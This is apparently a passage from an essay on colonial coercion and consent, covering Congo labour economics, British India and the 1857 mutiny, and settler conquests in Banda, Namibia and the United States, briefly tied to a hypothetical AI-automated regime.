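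Mining, then, doesn't in itself require rewards. The invented figures below compare a rubber post with a mine that uses expensive machinery. Suppose a broken machine costs 2,000 francs to repair, and that each year one in five workers breaks one if overseers drive them by force, but one in twenty does if the company pays and houses them well.

| Invented figures, francs per worker per year | Rubber, by force | Rubber, by rewards | Mine, by force | Mine, by rewards |
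|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 300 | 240 | 600 | 550 |
| Food, wages and housing | 20 | 140 | 100 | 250 |
| Overseers and guards | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Expected breakage | 0 | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| Left for the employer | 220 | 90 | 40 | 190 |

Force gets more output in both places, but in the mine the breakage costs more than the extra output is worth. If a repair costs R, the mine earns 440 − 0.2R by force and 290 − 0.05R by rewards, so the two methods are equally profitable when R is 1,000. If the workers have only picks and shovels and R is 200, force earns 400 and rewards earn 280. The mine's owner would then have the same reason to use overseers as the agent at the rubber post has.

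The rubber columns leave out the damage that careless tapping did to the vines. If Leopold's agents had owned the forest and expected to live off it for thirty years, they would have had to enter that damage in the breakage row, and force would have looked less profitable.

Skill works much like care. If training a man costs 300 francs and he leaves after six months, the company spends 600 francs a year on training for that job. If he stays six years, it spends 50. Chaining him might keep him there, but it wouldn't make him want to learn.

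Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, start from a different problem, which is how to get people to take the job in the first place. A worker who refuses it gets some alternative, worth ū, such as farming at home or working for someone else. The employer can spend money on what the model calls "guns", g. These include guards and anything else that makes refusing worse. Refusing then leaves the worker with only ū − g, so people accept the job if

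expected wage − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ ū − g.

Suppose a worker's alternative to the job is worth 10 to him, and he needs another 4 to make up for the effort. Without guns, the employer has to pay at least 14. If he spends enough on guns to make refusing worse by 8, he can pay 6. The hostage sheds of the Congo Free State made refusing worse, and so did Leopold's decree that villagers could not sell forest products to anyone else.

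In the model, the employer pays the wage only when the work succeeds. Guns let him pay a lower wage, and they save him more when workers work harder, because harder work succeeds more often. Coercion and effort therefore increase together. When workers have a better alternative, the employer has to pay more to get hard work, so he settles for less effort and has less use for guns.

A shortage of workers therefore has two opposite effects on coercion. It makes goods scarcer and raises their price, which makes each worker's output more valuable and force more profitable. But it also gives workers better alternatives, which makes force less profitable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that a shortage increases coercion only if it raises the price of the product more than the value of the alternatives. They add that employers who must buy guns before they know whether they will find workers have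 another reason to buy fewer when workers are scarce.

Historians had argued about these effects for decades before the model. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a working paper on serfdom, sums up the dispute. Evsey Domar thought that population loss in the fourteenth-century Black Death led landlords in eastern Europe to tighten serfdom. Robert Brenner objected that western Europe lost a similar share of its people, but coercion declined there. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's account, the outcome depended on whether peasants had towns to go to instead.

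### Which dates fit which explanation

The shift to wages in Katanga fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model well. By the late 1920s the Congo produced about 6 percent of the world's copper, so a shortage of miners in Katanga could not raise the world price much. The new Rhodesian mines competed for the same workers. Wages began to rise sharply soon after Rhodesia restricted recruitment in 1925, and three-year contracts became compulsory in 1927.

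Fenoaltea's explanation fits this date less well. Most of Katanga's mines were open pits, and Juif and Frankema mention an argument that these needed fewer skilled workers than Rhodesia's underground mines. If care and skill had been decisive, the Rhodesian companies should have settled their workers first. They were much slower, because men kept arriving voluntarily and the companies didn't have to house their families. The earlier example can account for this. If a rival opens near the mine with cheap tools, the owner has to spend either 200 more on guards to stop desertion or 50 more on wages. The owner then earns 200 by using force and 230 by using rewards, even though careless workers could do little damage.

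The Depression of the 1930s is a further test, since it ended the labour shortage but left the machinery in place. Union Minière cut its African workforce from 18,517 in 1930 to 5,065 in 1932. With plenty of men looking for work, desertion fell, accidents increased and the companies could neglect living conditions. But real wages did not collapse, and Union Minière went on training Congolese workers to replace Europeans. Europeans had become expensive to employ when the franc fell in the early 1920s, because the company paid many of them in sterling. It had one white worker for every nine Black ones in 1930 and one for every twenty by 1936, while the Rhodesian mines, where white workers kept skilled jobs for themselves, still had one for every eight.

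So competition for labour probably started the change, and the need for skilled workers helps explain why it continued. The company's pay scale supports this, since it kept pressed recruits at the bottom and let volunteers rise, much as Potosí had separated its carriers from its cutters.

Population decline is a weaker explanation. The Congo was already short of people in the 1890s, when Leopold's agents responded by taking hostages. Tyre makers were then paying high prices for rubber, and villagers had no other employer. So the same shortage coincided with terror in one period and maternity bonuses in another, as the model predicts. The bonuses do show that Union Minière wanted its next generation of workers to be born in the compounds.

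Parliamentary control works best as an explanation for the years from 1908 to 1914. It accounts for the inquiry into Lund, the removal of Dandoy and the arrest of five Lomami agents in 1912 after British consuls complained. It probably also hastened the end of the rubber tax, although the tax in Aruwimi had already fallen from about 184,000 kilos in 1907 to 79,000 in 1910, partly because the vines were running out. It does not explain what happened in Katanga, because Parliament was already responsible for the colony in 1922, when the government legalised whipping, and had no more power in 1927.

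The missionaries' influence explains the kind of schools the Congo got, and much of their spread. Rozenberg Quarterly follows one Catholic order whose main purpose remained conversion for most of the colonial period, which gave missionaries a reason to open schools even where there was nothing to mine. They also had allies in the administration. Edouard De Jonghe, a senior colonial official who toured the country in 1924–25, opposed secular village schools, partly because he thought they would lead to conflict with the missions. But the Catholic missions had been receiving land and subsidies since Leopold's time, long before miners' wages rose, and Juif finds the highest enrolment in Katanga, where the company had its own reasons to pay for schools.

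Officials and mission leaders drafted a school curriculum, with a strong emphasis on manual labour, while they were exiled in London during the First World War, before Kimbangu in 1921 and the school plan of 1924. Kimbangu may have made the government more afraid of unrest and keener to supervise teachers, but he can't have given it the idea of mass schooling. Fear of unrest fits the years after 1945 better, when resistance to Belgian rule was growing and the administration came to think that a contented middle class would keep the colony stable. That fear also explains why the government waited so long to open secondary schools, since a clerk with a diploma was useful to it but also a possible leader.

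Cotton fits Fenoaltea's argument poorly, because planters in the American South grew the same crop with gangs and whips and did not need films. The difference may be that Congolese growers worked on scattered plots, where an official might visit only a few times a season. Speeches and prizes cost less than an overseer in every field. The growers had no machinery to break and no other buyer, and the government kept the fines and prison sentences into the 1950s.

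## British India: rule through local soldiers and collaborators

The British in India had less need for forced labour than the rulers of the Congo did. Their government was funded mainly by land tax, and it needed Indians to collect the tax, keep the records and serve as most of its soldiers. The East India Company, a trading firm with its own armies, ran this government until the British state took over in 1858. Fewer than a thousand British civil servants held nearly all the senior posts before and after the change. The usual estimates put the subcontinent's population at around 200 million in the 1850s, and the 1881 census counted about 254 million people.

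At the start of 1857 Britain had roughly 45,000 European soldiers in India and some 230,000 Indian ones, or about five Indian soldiers for every British one. Most of the Indian troops in the largest of the Company's armies then mutinied. By the mid-1860s Britain had about 65,000 European soldiers and 135,000 Indian ones, which reduced the ratio to about two to one. This made the British much stronger relative to their own Indian troops, but hardly any stronger relative to the population, since there were around 4,000 inhabitants for every British soldier both before and after the mutiny.

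### Guha's account of colonial power

Ranajit Guha helped found Subaltern Studies, a group of historians who wrote about the politics of India's poor. His *Dominance without Hegemony* (1997) starts from dominance and subordination, which imply each other. Dominance consists of coercion and persuasion, and subordination consists of collaboration and resistance, in proportions that vary with the society and the moment. Hegemony is dominance in which persuasion outweighs coercion, but it still contains some coercion, because dominance requires it.

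Guha traces each of the four elements to one British idea and one Indian idea.

| Element | British idea | Indian idea |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Order | *Danda*, the ruler's authority to punish |
| Persuasion | Improvement | *Dharma*, here a superior's moral duty to protect inferiors |
| Collaboration | Obedience | *Bhakti*, devotion to a god or master |
| Resistance | Rightful dissent | Protest against a breach of *dharma* |

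Officials in India did things in the name of order that the law would not have let them do in Britain. They made villagers in the Kumaon hills carry baggage and clear ground for roads without pay. Workers on tea plantations in Assam signed contracts before they knew what the work was, and by law they could be arrested for breaking them. Landlords and caste councils also punished people themselves, and justified it by appealing to *danda*, the traditional Indian idea of a ruler's power to punish.

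Rightful dissent, the politics of meetings, petitions and strikes, relied on the English idea that subjects have rights, which protest in the name of *dharma*, or duty, did not need. One passage of the *Mahabharata*, the Sanskrit epic, tells subjects to kill a king who breaks his duty by failing to protect them. A belief that supported obedience could therefore also justify revolt, much as slaves in Georgia could use talk of protection against the masters who had used it.

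Guha calls the Raj, as British rule was known, "dominance without hegemony" because foreigners imposed it by conquest and ruled without Indian consent. For most of its history, no Indian could vote for anybody. Reforms in 1919 and 1935 raised the electorate from 3 to 14 percent of adults, an estimate Guha thinks is inflated, but left the main decisions to a viceroy appointed by London. There is no common unit for measuring coercion and persuasion, so saying that coercion outweighed persuasion is a judgement, though an easy one for the population as a whole.

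### Persuading the landlords

Guha does find persuasion in the Raj, most of it directed at people with property or education. In 1790 the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, wanted to give the landlords of Bengal permanent ownership of their estates at a fixed tax. He expected them to farm better, but he also wanted them to stay loyal if Bengal was invaded. He argued that a landlord secure in a profitable estate would have no reason to want a change of government, while one who feared a tax rise would listen to any rival who offered better terms. Cornwallis was trying to lower G, the gain from a successful rising, for a few thousand families who could have helped an enemy.

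Lord William Bentinck, governor-general from 1828 to 1835, promoted English education and social reform for similar reasons. He doubted that the British could count on anyone's help in an emergency, because most of the classes with influence and courage seemed to dislike them.

Guha writes that one can hardly exaggerate the success of improvement as a strategy, but later writes that it failed to overcome the regime's isolation. Both statements make sense if they refer to different people. Chatterjee (2022), in *Struggles for Hegemony have not Ceased*, reports a similar distinction in work on India since the 1990s, where scholars argue that big business has won hegemony over the urban middle class but only dominance over the rural poor. Guha's terms could describe the Raj in the same way, with something close to hegemony over many landlords and graduates but very little over the villages.

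Mohandas Gandhi believed in the British Empire for many years. During the Boer War of 1899–1902 he offered the British the services of Indians in South Africa and helped raise a corps of more than a thousand stretcher-bearers. He asked for no pay but expected something in return, writing that Indians who claimed the rights of British subjects should also do their duty. He lost faith in the empire after troops killed hundreds of people at Amritsar in 1919 and the authorities excused most of those responsible. At his trial in 1922 he said that many officials sincerely believed they were running one of the best systems in the world. He thought terror had taught Indians to pretend, which kept the officials ignorant.

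### Was Britain any different?

The sociologist Vivek Chibber disputes Guha's account of Europe. Guha holds that capitalists in England and France won real consent when they overthrew feudalism in the revolutions of the 1640s and 1789, and that capitalists in India, British and Indian, never did. In *Subaltern Studies Revisited*, Chibber (2014) argues that European capitalists were no keener than Indian ones to bring the poor into politics, and that the political culture their revolutions left behind was no more integrated than India's in 1948.

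Partha Chatterjee, another member of the Subaltern Studies group, had replied to an earlier version of this criticism. He argued that Guha was writing about how historians describe colonial India and made no claims of his own about the European revolutions, that by "bourgeoisie" in India Guha meant the middle-class leaders of the nationalist movement rather than capitalists, and that the Europe Guha had in mind was mid-twentieth-century Britain. Chibber rejects all three arguments by citing Guha's own text, where Guha mentions the bourgeoisie's "historic triumphs in England in 1648 and France in 1789" and treats the industrialist G. D. Birla as a leading member of the Indian bourgeoisie.

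Chibber is more accurate about what Guha wrote, and voting figures support his wider point. After the Reform Act of 1832, about one man in five could vote in England and Wales. That was roughly a tenth of all adults, less than the 14 percent Guha gives for India a century later. But British voters could remove a government, while Indian voters could not remove the viceroy. Chibber's criticism weakens Guha's explanation that Indian politics was shaped by a failure to repeat what Europe had done. It weakens his description of the Raj much less, because the tea workers' contracts were just as coercive even if English labourers were also badly off.

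Chatterjee also reports James C. Scott's complaint that the Subaltern Studies historians romanticised the peasant rebel, when open revolt is rare and most resistance is quiet. If Scott was right, the British could usually tolerate their subjects' disapproval as long as it stayed quiet.

### Robinson and the bargains of empire

In a 1972 essay, the British historian Ronald Robinson asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had controlled the societies of Asia and Africa, and how small nationalist elites had then persuaded them to leave. According to *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, his answer was that local collaborators helped to create, preserve and eventually dissolve the European empires.

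Robinson thought a collaborator had to satisfy both the Europeans and his own people. A prince or landlord delivered taxes and kept order in return for benefits such as title to land or troops to use against a rival. But he could do this only while his own people still listened to him. If the Europeans asked for too much, he lost his following and became useless to them, and if they asked for too little, the empire did not pay. Robinson believed that colonial rulers left, or had to leave, once they ran out of people willing to make such bargains. Gandhi's campaign of non-cooperation, which began in 1920, rested on much the same idea.

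In the late eighteenth century the Nizam, ruler of the large southern state of Hyderabad, wanted British troops to use against his Indian enemies. The first British envoys to his court had to follow its customs, and his courtiers regarded them as possible clients. The terms later shifted in Britain's favour. *Indian Polity*, a Victorian account of the administration, describes the resulting force as two brigades that the Nizam paid for and European officers commanded. By 1857 almost every Indian state had a contingent of this kind.

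A collaborator did not have to think well of the British. Ghulam Husain Khan came from a family that had served the Mughal emperors and the rulers of Bengal, and in the 1770s he offered his services to the Company. But he also wrote that its corrupt officials were draining Bengal's wealth and would never understand the country. The Company needed him to believe only that it would last and would pay him.

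Bührer and colleagues concede that Robinson's thesis may have been something of a truism, though most earlier historians had ignored it. They also object that he concentrated on elites, and point out that colonial states usually turned to violence when cooperation failed. The theory could also be circular, because historians can attribute any empire's survival to having enough collaborators and any empire's fall to running out of them. Testing it requires a bargain whose terms are known from other evidence and that later broke down. The Company's bargain with its soldiers is about the best documented example.

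### The cartridges

Early in 1857 the Bengal Army began introducing a new rifle, the Enfield. Its powder and bullet came in a greased paper cartridge, which soldiers tore open with their teeth. A rumour spread that the grease contained fat from cows, which Hindus hold sacred, and from pigs, which Muslims consider unclean. Many of the sepoys (Indian infantrymen) concluded that the government meant to destroy their religion and make them Christians.

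The government let the men mix their own grease and told them to tear the paper by hand. This didn't help, because a soldier who already suspected a plot could take the concession as an admission. At Meerut in April, 85 cavalrymen refused cartridges of the old type, which had no suspect grease on them. On 9 May their commanders put them in irons in front of the other regiments. The next day the Indian troops at Meerut rose, killed several officers, freed the prisoners and set off for Delhi, where they declared the elderly Mughal emperor their ruler. "We kept repeating they had no cause for distrust," a member of parliament recalled in 1865, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

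The cartridge was unusually well suited to changing what sepoys expected each other to do. Most grievances affect some men more than others, and a soldier can hide what he feels about them. But the army was going to issue the same cartridge to every regiment, and each man would have to accept or refuse it on parade, so a sepoy could work out that thousands of others faced the same choice. The Victorian historian T. Rice Holmes thought that the regiments also wrote to each other and agreed to refuse. It is still uncertain whether they had planned anything beyond refusal.

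David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, reviews a long dispute over how much religion mattered in causing the mutiny. S. N. Sen and R. C. Majumdar, in histories written for the centenary in 1957, both treated religion as the chief motive. David argues that the essential cause was conditions of service in the Bengal Army, and that its soldiers used caste to hide other complaints. Their grievances about their work were growing, their relations with their European officers had worsened, and discipline had slackened. A rule of 1856 also made new recruits liable to serve overseas, which many high-caste Hindus thought polluting.

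David notes that the Company's separate armies in Madras and Bombay also contained Hindus and Muslims and stayed almost entirely loyal, so an insult to religion can't be the whole explanation. But the Bengal Army recruited far more high-caste men than the Madras Army did, and such men had more to lose from ritual pollution. The two motives are also hard to separate in practice, because a man who trusts his officers may believe them when they say the grease is harmless.

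The sepoys also knew that the British depended on them, as even a tyrant depends on his guards in Hume's argument. Sir John Kaye, the mutiny's first major historian, wrote that the sepoy had become "more sensible of the extent to which we were dependent upon his fidelity".

### Who stayed loyal, and who joined in

David counts only seven of the Bengal Army's 74 regular infantry regiments as loyal. Not all the others rebelled, because the British disarmed many of them before their men had done anything, and nobody can tell what those men would have done. Disarming regiments was risky. It took weapons from possible mutineers, but it also showed loyal soldiers that their loyalty might not protect them, which made rebellion more attractive.

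To recapture Delhi and the Ganges valley, the British relied on soldiers from elsewhere, including Sikhs from the Punjab and Gurkhas from Nepal. Many Sikhs disliked the Bengal sepoys, who had helped the Company conquer the Punjab eight years earlier, so they did not need to think highly of British rule to fight for it.

Civilians rebelled too, above all in Awadh, a kingdom the Company had annexed in 1856. Many sepoys came from Awadh, and the new administration had taken villages from the great landlords there. Sen found general public sympathy for the rising only in Awadh and the district of Shahabad. David thinks the civilian revolt would almost certainly not have happened without the mutiny. If he is right, people in Awadh hated the annexation for a year but did not endanger it until the soldiers stopped obeying. In Bengal, the landlords whose loyalty Cornwallis had tried to secure mostly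 supported the government.

### Rebuilding the army

A commission under Jonathan Peel, the secretary of state for war, considered how to prevent another mutiny. According to Hansard, it proposed 80,000 European soldiers and 190,000 sepoys. The government ended up with fewer of both. The last column of the table shows what share of the Indian soldiers would have had to mutiny to match the number of British troops. The figures for 1857 and the 1860s are rounded.

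| | British troops | Indian troops | Indian soldiers per British soldier | Share needed to match the British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1857 | 45,000 | 230,000 | 5.1 | 20% |
| Peel's proposal | 80,000 | 190,000 | 2.4 | 42% |
| Mid-1860s | 65,000 | 135,000 | 2.1 | 48% |

In 1857 there was one British soldier in India for every five Indian soldiers, so mutineers could match the British in numbers if a fifth of the Indian soldiers joined them. A few years later they needed almost half. This made each soldier wait for more of his comrades to mutiny before joining them, as a harsher punishment would have done, but it gave no one a new grievance. The army also took nearly all the artillery away from Indian units, so mutineers who matched the British in numbers would still have been weaker. The government kept to this policy for decades, and Hansard (1930) gives a ratio of one British soldier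 to 2.4 Indian ones.

The commission also wanted to mix men of different castes and regions within each regiment, to make it harder for them to plan together. Officials in the Punjab warned that men who served side by side might lose their prejudices and come to trust each other. The army later put different communities in separate companies of the same regiment, which kept them apart without giving any community its own regiment. It also shifted its recruiting north, towards Punjabis and others the British called "martial races".

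British soldiers also resisted the government. When it transferred the Company's European troops to the Crown in 1859 without asking them, many protested that they had enlisted with the Company, and they came close to mutiny. *Composition of the British Army after the Mutiny* describes how the government granted them some of their old privileges. The government also let about 10,000 men leave and paid for their passage home.

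The British made concessions to powerful Indians for the same reason. In a proclamation of 1858, Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' treaties and not to interfere with religion. In Awadh most rebel landlords got their estates back, often at the expense of the villagers who farmed them. Officials began compiling regular confidential reports on the Indian-language newspapers that clerks, lawyers and teachers read. Most villagers couldn't read a newspaper, and no one made a comparable effort to find out what they thought.

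British rule lasted another ninety years after 1857, so a government evidently could neglect the approval of most of its subjects while paying close attention to its soldiers, landlords and clerks. But the soldiers were villagers too. Kaye thought the sepoy shared the feelings of large classes of his countrymen, and several later historians have explained the mutiny by the conditions of peasants in the districts where the army recruited. Recruiting in the Punjab only moved this problem to another province. During the First World War, officials there bribed and beat villagers into enlisting, and sometimes shot those who refused. By 1919, the year of the killings at Amritsar in the Punjab, the province that supplied the most soldiers had new reasons to resent the British.

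## Conquests that did not need the local people's labour

The British in India needed Punjabi recruits, and Leopold needed rubber gatherers. An AI-automated regime would need neither. The closest precedents are conquests in which the newcomers wanted land and had little use for the people living on it. The Dutch in the Banda Islands, the Germans in South West Africa and the United States in the West all came close to this, though they still needed human soldiers and workers. Their treatment of the local people differed widely.

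### Land or labour

The historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished colonies that lived off the people they had conquered, and so had to keep the conquered society going, from settler colonies. In a settler colony, as E-International Relations summarises his argument, the economic prize was the land itself, and the people on it were an obstacle. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) called settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". He used "elimination" to mean anything that ended a people's separate existence on the land, including killing, expulsion, confinement to reservations and assimilation. In an interview, The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism*, he described assimilation as getting rid of Native people "by converting them into settlers".

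Wolfe's most striking evidence is how white Americans classified people by ancestry. They tended to count anyone with a Black ancestor as Black, and the child of an enslaved mother was a slave, so slaveholders gained workers. But they often treated people of mixed Native ancestry as not Native enough to claim a share of tribal land, so each generation of intermarriage left fewer claimants.

Most historians who have used Wolfe's scheme have also criticised it. Some say colonists relied on far more Native labour than it suggests. Wolfe (2013) accepted that colonists usually begin by trying to get Native people to work for them, but he treated industries that kept using their labour, such as Andean mining and Australian cattle ranching, as exceptions. The historian Robin D. G. Kelley objected that the scheme leaves out Africa, where settlers took people's land and then made them work on it.

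"Elimination" also covers so much that the theory is hard to refute. If a massacre and a school both count, almost anything a settler government does will fit, and the theory can't be used to predict which to expect. The distinction between conquerors who needed local labour and those who didn't works better as a matter of degree, since most wanted some. It is more useful to ask how much they would lose if the local people were gone.

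### The Banda Islands, 1621

Until the middle of the eighteenth century, nutmeg and mace grew only on the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia. According to Het Scheepvaartmuseum's *History Banda Islands*, the Dutch East India Company was willing to do anything to get a monopoly. It first pressed village leaders to agree to contracts under which they would sell to nobody else. The islanders kept selling to Javanese and English traders, partly because they grew little food of their own and Asian merchants brought them rice. The monopoly required thousands of people to refuse a better price, and the company never persuaded them to.

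In 1621 the Dutch East India Company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded Great Banda, the largest island, on the grounds that the islanders had broken the contract. Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor* describes what followed. Coen's men arrested 44 chiefs on suspicion of plotting to assassinate him, questioned them on the rack and executed them. They deported about 800 people to Batavia, the company's headquarters on Java. Most of the dead had fled to the mountains and died there of hunger and hardship.

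A common estimate is that about 15,000 people lived on the islands before the conquest and that only 1,000 survived. The first figure is a guess, and the difference between the two isn't a death toll, because an unknown number of people escaped by boat. Some settled in the Kei Islands, where their descendants still speak Bandanese.

The company divided the nutmeg gardens among Dutch settlers and replaced the islanders with colonists and enslaved people, according to the wiki Samurai Archives. It still needed labour, but it could get it from slave traders, as Jamaican planters did. It kept some of the surviving Bandanese to teach the newcomers how to tend the trees, and had little use for these Bandanese once the newcomers had learned.

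The company killed or deported nearly all the islanders, so few were left who could sell to other buyers. It still had to manage what people believed, because the new workers could also run away or rebel, and the settlers needed them to think they would be caught.

### German South West Africa, 1904–08

South West Africa, now Namibia, was a German colony with a few thousand white settlers. In January 1904 the Herero, a cattle-keeping people, rose against German rule. They had lost land and water to settlers and faced discrimination under German law. German History in Documents and Images' *Letter from Samuel Maharero, Paramount Chief of the Herero People* reports that the Herero killed about 150 settlers and that the colony's 766 soldiers could not put the revolt down. Germany sent 14,000 more soldiers under General Lothar von Trotha.

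Trotha defeated the Herero at the Waterberg in August and drove them into the Omaheke desert. On 2 October he issued a proclamation, which The Namibian's *German general Von Throtha's order for the Ovaherero extermination* prints in English. In it he declared that the Herero were no longer German subjects, offered 5,000 marks for their paramount chief, Samuel Maharero, and told the whole nation to leave the country. Troops would shoot any Herero, armed or unarmed, found inside the German border. They would no longer take in women and children, but would drive them back or fire on them.

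*The great General of the Kaiser* uses the authentic text of this order, held in the Botswana National Archives, to answer some writers who have denied that it existed or that it mattered much. The killing had begun before the order. Executed Today's *1904 Herero prisoners at the command of Lothar von Trotha* (2013) points to diaries in which soldiers and settlers recorded killing prisoners and noncombatants well before October.

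Trotha still tried to influence what people believed. To convince the Herero that staying meant death, his men hanged some captives and sent others back into the desert with copies of the proclamation in their own language. He also still needed his soldiers' cooperation and wanted them to keep thinking of themselves as decent men. In a further order, he told them to fire over the heads of women and children to make them run, and to remember the good reputation of the German soldier.

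The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, had argued against extermination months earlier. Wikipedia's *Herero and Namaqua genocide* quotes him calling it a grave economic mistake, because "We need the Herero as cattle breeders ... and especially as labourers". The political theorist Mahmood Mamdani thinks that officials who opposed annihilation did so largely for this reason. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, made the economic argument too, but he also told the emperor that Trotha's policy was unchristian and would damage Germany's reputation. The chief of the general staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, sympathised with Trotha's aim but thought the army was not strong enough to achieve it.

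Wilhelm II withdrew the order in December 1904, after what German History in Documents and Images' *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order* calls a public outcry in Germany. Concerns about labour, religion, reputation and military weakness all favoured withdrawal, so it is hard to say which of them moved him. The army then put surviving Herero in camps and made them build railways and work for private firms and settlers, which shows how much the colony wanted workers. It did the same to the Nama, a people further south who had rebelled in October. But it fed the prisoners worse than an employer would have if he had needed them for the next ten years. By the army's own figures, 7,682 of about 17,000 prisoners, or 45 percent, died between October 1904 and March 1907.

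From 1907 the colony required every African over the age of seven to carry a numbered metal tag, and it treated those without a job as vagrants. *Planning Frenzy*, a study of forced labour and expulsion in the colony, acknowledges the frequent objection that accounts focused on German policy make Africans look passive and totally dominated. In practice the colony needed African labour, as Leutwein had argued, and settlers were so short of workers that they hid those who ran away from other settlers, which gave the survivors a little room to choose whom they worked for.

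Nobody counted the Herero before the war, and estimates of their number run from about 40,000 to 100,000. The Germans counted some 15,000 in 1911, so the population had fallen by 62 percent if it started at 40,000, 81 percent if it started at 80,000, and 85 percent if it started at 100,000. These differences account for much of the disagreement among published figures. Executed Today says well over half died, and German History in Documents and Images estimates 80 percent. *General Lothar Von Trotha Extermination Order against the Herero* puts the loss at nearly 90 percent, which would require a starting population of more than 120,000, higher than most historians accept. Some of the missing, including Maharero, had escaped to British territory.

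The settlers needed the Herero much more than the Dutch needed the Bandanese, but they could not protect the workforce they wanted. The decision belonged to General Trotha, whose army lived on supplies from Germany and who would go home when the war ended. Like the rubber agents in the Congo, he did not suffer from the loss of workers. He later wrote that the colony could not do without Africans at first, but that they would eventually have to disappear.

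### Refusing a ruler who needs nothing

The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed the modern version of the doctrine that rulers depend on their subjects. He thought a ruler's power came from other people, who supplied labour, skills, money, information and violence. In *Social Power and Political Freedom* (1980) he argued that a ruler would weaken roughly in proportion to how much of this help people withheld, and that a regime was close to its end if they could keep refusing despite the punishments.

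*Nonviolence theory* (Martin and Varney, 2003) quotes Sharp's summary that "Obedience is at the heart of political power". Sharp catalogued 198 ways of withdrawing obedience, including strikes, boycotts and deliberate incompetence. Martin and Varney find his theory most useful against military dictatorships, where it is obvious who rules, and weak at explaining why people so often do nothing. Sharp's reasons for obedience, such as habit, fear and lack of confidence, are mostly facts about individuals.

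Critics have long said that nonviolence works only against fairly gentle rulers, since withdrawing consent is no use if the ruler kills you. Brian Martin replies in *Power in Nonviolence Theory* (Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, 2010) that this misreads Sharp, because rulers also need the consent of their soldiers, prison guards and executioners, and of whoever feeds and arms them.

Martin's reply is correct, but like Hume's remark about a despot's guards, it saves the doctrine by limiting it to the enforcers. One of Trotha's officers, Ludwig von Estorff, saw Herero families fleeing from one waterhole to the next and told Trotha that they had been punished enough. Trotha refused to stop, and his soldiers continued the pursuit. Sharp's theory implies that Estorff and his men had the power to end it, but the Herero could not make them disobey.

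Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace research, thought the oppressed could sometimes reach rulers who saw them as barely human, but only with help from someone closer to those rulers. That person might have to work through someone closer still. Galtung called this "the great chain of nonviolence".

The political scientist Ralph Summy added that the link can break even without social distance, because a ruler may be just as ruthless towards people who have nothing he wants, whatever he thinks of them. Summy's example of a chain that worked for a time is the 1953 prisoners' strike at the Soviet labour camp at Vorkuta. Russian guards sympathised with the strikers, slipped them supplies and carried leaflets between the camps. When the authorities replaced these guards with soldiers who spoke no Russian, the strike eventually collapsed. The companies in the Congo recruited sentries from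 far away for similar reasons.

Summy also used the chain to explain the American civil rights movement. He thought white Southerners hardly depended on Black Southerners, and that Black Southerners succeeded by winning over Northerners with influence in Washington. This probably understates how much white businesses needed Black Southerners. Most riders on Montgomery's buses were Black, and when they stopped riding in December 1955, the bus company lost most of its income. Northern opinion and federal courts still mattered a great deal, because the city held out for a year until the Supreme Court ruled against it.

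Sharp's theory leaves out the ruler's ability to replace people who refuse to work. Suppose a group's work is worth v to the ruler, replacing the group would cost r, and killing or expelling it would cost c. If the group strikes, the ruler can either make concessions or pay r + c to remove and replace the group. The most the strikers can win is the smaller of v and r + c. If v is 100, r is 30 and c is 20, they can win concessions worth up to 50. If slave traders then bring r down to 10, the limit falls to 30, even though the work is still worth 100.

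When the ruler has no use for the group's work, v is zero and a strike wins nothing. If he wants their land, they are protected by c, the cost of getting rid of them. If the land is worth 40 to him, he will hold back or bargain while c is 60, but not once it has fallen to 20. They can still raise c by fighting, or by finding allies who will punish the ruler for what he does. The Herero had allies of a sort in the missionaries and politicians who complained in Germany, but by the time the emperor acted, thousands had already died in the desert.

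### American boarding schools

The United States made treaties with Native peoples for much the same reason. Francis A. Walker, an economist and former commissioner of Indian affairs, argued in *The Indian Question* (1874) that the government did not make these treaties "out of good-nature". The United States was clearly the stronger side, but taking the land by violence alone would have required more force than the government was ready to use. Congress stopped making treaties in 1871, as railways and settlers spread across the West and made resistance harder.

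The United States set out to change what Native children believed, which self-interest alone would not lead us to expect from a government that wanted Native land but did not need Native labour. The 1890 census counted about 248,000 Native people in a population of 63 million. Some worked for wages, but no major industry depended on them. Yet Congress raised its spending on Indian schools from $20,000 in 1877 to more than $2.9 million in 1900.

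Carlisle, the best-known boarding school, opened in Pennsylvania in 1879. Its founder, the army officer Richard Henry Pratt, wanted to "kill the Indian" in each pupil "and save the man". Teachers cut the children's hair, gave them English names, punished them for speaking their own languages and taught them Christianity and manual trades. In 1893 Congress allowed officials to withhold rations from parents who kept their children at home. In 2024 the Interior Department reported that there had been 417 federal boarding schools and that at least 973 children had died at them. It estimated that the government spent over $23 billion, in recent prices, on these schools and related policies from 1871 to 1969.

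Officials often defended the schools as a saving. Carl Schurz, secretary of the interior from 1877 to 1881, said that Native people faced a choice between extermination and civilisation. Historians also attribute to him the calculation that killing one Indian in war cost nearly a million dollars, while eight years of schooling cost $1,200. The attribution is second-hand, and the government's accounts roughly support only the schooling figure. Officials budgeted $175 a year for each boarding pupil around 1890, or $1,400 over eight years. The same accounts put the cost of fighting and controlling Native peoples up to 1890 at $845 million. The census office estimated that about 30,000 of them had died in the wars, so the average cost per death was about $28,000, which is far less than a million dollars but about twenty times the cost of the schooling.

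The timing is a bigger problem for Schurz's argument that the schools were a cheap substitute for war. The government spent far more on them in the 1890s, when organised armed resistance was almost over, than it had while war was likely. Fear of war does fit Carlisle's first year. The Indian Office told Pratt to recruit from the Lakota, who had fought the army only three years before, because the children would be hostages for their people's good behaviour. Sentries in the Congo held men's wives for a similar purpose.

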